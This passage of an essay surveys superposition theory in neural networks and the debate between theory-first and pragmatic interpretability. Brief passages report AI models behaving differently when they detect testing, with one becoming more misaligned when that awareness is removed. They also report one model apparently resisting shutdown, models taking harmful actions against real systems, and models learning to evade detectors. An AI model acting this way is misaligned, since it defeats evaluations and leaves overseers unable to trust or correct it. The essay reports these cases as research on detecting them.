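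Gibson's trained network closely resembles a Bloom filter, a standard way of storing a set compactly. In a Bloom filter, every token has a binary code that marks certain positions. To store a set, the filter marks all the positions of its members, and it counts a token as present if all of that token's positions are marked. It never leaves out a member, but it occasionally includes a non-member whose positions all happen to be marked by members' codes. The network made errors of this kind. On most inputs it spread nearly all the probability evenly over the right tokens, and on rare inputs it included an extra one. For each token, the network's input and output weights also marked the same positions.

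Such a network would not meet the definition of ε-linear representation, which allows no exceptions, even though its answers are nearly always right. If trained networks generally work like this, error bounds that hold for most inputs describe them better than worst-case bounds. Gibson could not fully explain how the network made the probabilities so even, and says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

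### Memorised facts

Language models can reproduce a great many facts, which is an indirect reason to expect that they compute in superposition. GPT-2 can complete sentences about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. The vector for "Michael" can't hold everything about every Michael, so the model must combine it with the context, for example by computing "Michael" AND "Jordan" AND "sport" to get basketball. Researchers commonly assume that the ordinary neuron layers compute these ANDs. If a model has memorised more facts than those layers have neurons, it would seem to need more ANDs than neurons.

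The capacities these models predict are plausible for trained networks. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a construction that stores F facts in a neuron layer with on the order of F log F weights. The construction's capacity is within about a factor of ten of that of trained layers. A wide layer has many weights per neuron, so it can store far more facts than it has neurons.

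The argument assumes that every fact needs its own AND, but an experiment with names shows that this can be false. The task was to use six neurons to tell whether a first name and a last name belong to the same person, given a list of eight famous athletes. A design in superposition solves it by having each neuron respond to four of the athletes and each athlete activate three neurons. "Peyton Manning" then gets votes from three neurons, while the mismatched "Peyton Ruth" gets votes from only two.

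A trained network of the same size used this voting method in a couple of its neurons. The others gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, so the total, t, is zero for a real pair. Two neurons, ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), are enough to detect any nonzero t. In principle they can handle any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one pair.

This trick gives only a yes or no. It doesn't preserve which athlete the name belongs to, and a model would need that to get to "basketball". So the memorisation argument still holds for facts that lead to many different answers, though the *Rotations in Superposition* post suggests that facts with the same answer may share neurons. The argument is based on what a model needs rather than on direct observation of the mechanism.

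### Signs of error correction in language models

More direct evidence comes from disturbing a model's activations. In 2024 Heimersheim and Jake Mendel reported "activation plateaus" in GPT-2. Small changes to an activation vector at one layer have almost no effect on later layers, but the effect grows quickly once the change is large enough. A network with error-correction layers should behave this way, but a network could be robust to small changes for many other reasons, so plateaus alone are weak evidence.

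Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction. If a model removes interference but keeps its features, it should react more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. They found likely feature directions in six language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then changed the activations at an early layer and recorded how large the change had to be before the second-to-last layer responded strongly.

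Let a₀ and b₀ be the sizes of change needed along each of two directions alone, and a and b the amounts along each in a mixture that just produces the same response. The measurements fit the curve

(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, mixtures are no different from the original directions once each direction is rescaled. Such a response can single out at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition. Error correction that protects individual features therefore needs p above 2.

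In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder (a tool meant to split activations into rarely active features), and 2.16 for directions chosen for their large effect on later layers. It was 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired prompts. Results for matched prompts were also above 2 in the other five models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold and the type of text.

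The effect is consistent but small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, a p of 2.3 means that an even mixture of the two has to be about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy error-correcting network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

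Even a large effect would not show that a language model computes more functions than it has neurons. The experiment doesn't identify any functions that a layer computes, and a network might remove noise from stored features without computing many new ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may come from some other kind of learned robustness, or from a mechanism that returns activations to the curved surface where they normally lie. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

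## Whether interpretability should start from theory

In September 2023, almost a year before the paper by Hänni and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq debated Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had published the post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* the previous month. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Bushnaq agreed that the field had so far been of almost no practical use. Bushnaq blamed this on researchers asking what each neuron responds to, as if neurons were the basic variables of the network's program. Bushnaq compared this to recording a laptop's transistors and asking which one is the Safari transistor. To understand the laptop, one would first need a general mapping from transistors to program code.

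The case for starting from theory generalises this complaint. On this view, every tool relies on an assumption about what a feature is, and a wrong assumption can mislead researchers without warning. Exact mathematical models are then valuable because they expose such assumptions and provide test cases with known answers. Hänni and colleagues make parts of this argument but do not make it as a whole. They wanted insight into how real networks compute, and they do not say that practical work should wait for theory.

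### Hidden assumptions

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector by a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. It therefore assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. The usual version in 2024 also used a ReLU to read each feature. Hänni and colleagues point out that this use of a ReLU follows the definition of Elhage and colleagues, and may be a poor choice if networks store features ε-linearly.

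But not every tool makes an assumption of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Their method doesn't require features to be sparse or to be directions, but it rewards any description that helps rebuild the vector, including descriptions of information the model never uses.

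Better evidence shows that wrong assumptions can go unnoticed. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in interpretability. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes a statistical remedy, in which researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. So one can accept that wrong assumptions can go unnoticed without concluding that the field needs a theory of superposition.

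Test cases with known answers have also proved useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a language model, because its true features are unknown. A test case can mislead, though, if its builders are wrong about how it works. For example, the advantage of the 100-function network that Braun and colleagues trained came from an accidental mixing of inputs. The hand-designed circuits of 2024 avoid this problem because every weight has a known purpose, but a tool that works on them may still fail on a language model organised differently.

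### What the theory recommended

Hänni and colleagues drew several practical lessons from their models, which makes it possible to ask how good the theory's advice has been.

The most useful lesson is that probes may find properties a model doesn't use. In 2024 Samuel Marks reported that linear probes could read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of properties from language models. An XOR is true when exactly one of the two properties holds, for example when a text is in French or about cats but not both. It is hard to see what use a model would have for these XORs, and Hänni and colleagues suggest that it may have none, since the random layers that make every pairwise AND readable also make every XOR readable.

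Readable XORs could make a lie-detection probe fail outside its training data. If all the training examples are in English, "lie" and "lie XOR French" have the same value on every one. A probe that reads the XOR would then get a perfect score in training but get every French example wrong.

Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses a property, even if the probe's direction explains 80% of the variance. They extend the warning to features from sparse autoencoders. The warning has held up well, and people who otherwise doubt the value of theory accept it. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven co-authors set out a different strategy for the field in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They also want evidence that changing a model's activations along a direction changes its behaviour, and give less weight to whether the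 direction looks meaningful. But the warning was not new. Meloux and colleagues cite a critique of probes from 2021. The theory added a possible reason for the problem. For some purposes the problem doesn't matter, because a probe that reliably flags harmful requests is useful whether or not the model uses the property the probe detects.

Hänni and colleagues also recommended making dictionaries much larger, to match the roughly d² features they thought a layer could compute with (16 million if d is 4,000). Most dictionaries at the time were smaller, and they expected larger ones to do better on practical tasks. This recommendation assumes that a network holds close to the maximum number of features it could.

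The evidence since then is mixed. The Google DeepMind team found that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in their error, which suggests that the smaller ones were too small. But the team also saw no sign that the error would disappear. Bushnaq's early work on GPT-2 Small has rarely found more parts than neurons in a layer, which suggests that the right number of parts may be far below d². To test the recommendation directly, researchers would have to compare dictionaries of different sizes, up to d², on the same practical task.

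Hänni and colleagues also suggested replacing the ReLU in autoencoders, which removes only negative interference. Their proposed filter would set every reading between −ε and ε to zero and leave larger readings, positive or negative, unchanged. In support, they cited early results in which a one-sided filter, which keeps only readings above ε, did better than a ReLU.

Those results support using a threshold, but not keeping large negative readings. The theory gives no reason to keep them either, since a feature that is 0 or 1 never reads below −ε. The two-sided filter would matter only for features that can be negative, and these models don't include such features. The Google DeepMind team also found autoencoder designs with lower error, but could not tell how much a lower error mattered.

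### Theory as a safety strategy

None of this advice shows that safety depends on theory, but others have argued that it does, including Hoogland (2025), who used the example of steam engines in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers had improved the engines by trial and error, raising the pressure as they went. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a boat at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, which explained why hotter, higher-pressure engines were more efficient, came decades later.

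Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's AI systems, and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These may not be enough for more powerful systems, because two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. For example, one might only be pretending to be aligned. Hoogland argues that to tell them apart, researchers need to know how a network's internal structure leads to its behaviour.

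The story also partly supports the other side. The committee could make its practical recommendations without thermodynamics. Also, Hoogland was presenting singular learning theory, which is about how the shape of the loss landscape (the error as a function of the weights) affects which solutions a network learns, and not about superposition.

People with this outlook have met at the ILIAD conferences, which are intended to put AI alignment on mathematical foundations. The first was a five-day event in Berkeley in the summer of 2024, planned for more than 100 people. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions, and organised tracks covered singular learning theory (led by Hoogland), computational mechanics, agent foundations and causal models of incentives. Superposition had no track of its own. The announcement listed Bushnaq among the confirmed speakers, but not Hänni, Mendel,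 Vaintrob or Chan. ILIAD (2025) announced a second conference, ODYSSEY, for 25–29 August 2025, with plans for peer-reviewed proceedings.

### The pragmatic case

The pragmatic approach grew partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a readable version of any activation vector. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simpler and need less compute. The team had expected them to do better because it thought a classifier built from a few interpretable features would be more robust.

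In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had similar results. Simple methods did about as well as autoencoders at finding spurious correlations and low-quality data, where autoencoders had at first looked promising. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers still thought it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions. Google DeepMind also continues to rate autoencoders highly for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person or place.

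Nanda and colleagues were most bothered by how long it had taken them to learn this. They had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder reconstructed activations, and they learned little from six months of this work about whether the method was useful. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones, and then trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probes.

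Their favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could detect when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team did not need a full account of the model, because the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour, though they doubt this happened. Theory is meant to help with questions like this, about what a direction represents.

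They give other reasons for the change. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within two to five years, and they especially value work that pays off in that time. Complete explanations still seem far out of reach. For example, when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.

Nanda and colleagues hold research on toy models to a higher standard, because an artificial setting may have quirks that don't carry over to large models. This standard would apply to most of the experiments on computation in superposition. But they consider superposition, both in storage and in computation, a reasonable priority for people who expect AGI to differ greatly from current models, because it has stayed relevant for years and across architectures. They also list Lawrence Chan, who helped to inspire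 the other side of this debate, among the people who influenced their pragmatic views.

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction. It had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude models have taken harmful actions against real computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

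Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which counts against part of the 2025 advice. Nanda and colleagues had good results from reading a model's written reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, its reasoning showed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and clearer instructions solved the problem. Unwritten thinking increases the need for tools that look inside the model, though not necessarily the need for complete explanations. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, one such tool, natural language autoencoders, revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

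### Replies from the ambitious side

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a personal defence of the original goal. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, whereas adding print statements gives one small clue at a time. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works now.

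Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. One test is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and see how much the model's performance drops. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit. By the strictest measures, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to make. But these measures can't yet rank methods, so researchers have to use less strict ones.

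Gao measures progress against a 2022 circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name to complete a sentence. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the new circuits come from models trained to have few connections, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

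One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question perfectly, the commenter argued, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to give better answers than today's methods do, the commenter added, it is unclear how this differs from pragmatic work. Another commenter defended ambitious work because simpler methods may stop working once people rely on them. If developers train a model against a detector, the model may learn to evade it, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

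Segerie had raised a related doubt in 2023, pointing out that the name-completion circuit was already large and still incomplete, though it covered only one narrow behaviour. Segerie added that some of what a chess program knows may be memorised endgames, which have no short description. Bushnaq answered that a network with more weights than training examples could not do well on new examples unless its algorithm had a description shorter than the training data. Bushnaq also argued that memorised facts would be stored like files on a disk, and that researchers could separate them from the rest of the network.

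This is a good reason to expect structure, but it doesn't show that people could read it. A description a thousand times shorter than a training set of ten trillion words would still be ten billion words long. Automated researchers might manage something that long, and the second commenter mentions automation as one reason for optimism.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want work on it to stop. Gao admits that complete reverse-engineering may be impossible. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years could therefore agree with Gao about how networks work and still choose the pragmatic approach. Other questions do not depend on timing, such as whether networks divide into simple parts and whether those parts are in superposition.

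### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a network's parts without assuming that they are neurons or directions in activation space. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for components that add up to the network's original weights. The components should be simple, and only a few of them should be needed to reproduce the output on any one input. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), removes random amounts of the components it predicts are unnecessary, and penalises the decomposition if the output changes.

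This suits the theory well. In a network that computes in superposition, many small circuits share the same weights. A method of this kind could in principle separate more circuits than there are neurons. It might also avoid the problem with XORs, because a component counts only if the output depends on it. An XOR that a probe can read but the network never uses should not get its own component.

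Gao lists APD and SPD among the promising directions for ambitious interpretability, but Bushnaq's early results on GPT-2 Small bear more on the theory than on safety. If they hold up, they suggest that parameter decomposition works on a real language model but that the model has much less superposition than the theory allows. To satisfy Nanda and colleagues, parameter decomposition would also have to beat simpler methods on a practical task, such as finding a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

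### Whether the premise is true

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that proposing superposition, the theory's starting point, was a mistake. Cammarata had co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that proposed it. That article's main example was a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has since found that no later neuron recovers it.

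Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

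Cammarata reports similar results for language models. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, examined the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of the sides had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to have several functions may have started with one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

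These figures are a problem for the theory because Hänni and colleagues expected a network making heavy use of superposition to have few sparse features confined to one or a few neurons. If Cammarata is right, many features are confined this way. However, the percentages depend on how many weak activations the audit counts, and a neuron with one main function could still contribute weakly to many other computations.

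Superposition could also exist in a more limited form. A language model has far more neurons in total than dimensions in the vector that passes between its layers. Even if every neuron represented a single feature, the model might have to store their outputs as overlapping directions in that vector. It would then store features in superposition without computing more functions than it has neurons.

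Hänni and colleagues had acknowledged that this kind of failure was possible. Besides noting specific limits of their models, they warned that their whole view of neural computation might be "thoroughly confused", and they saw much room for an account better grounded in both principle and experiment.
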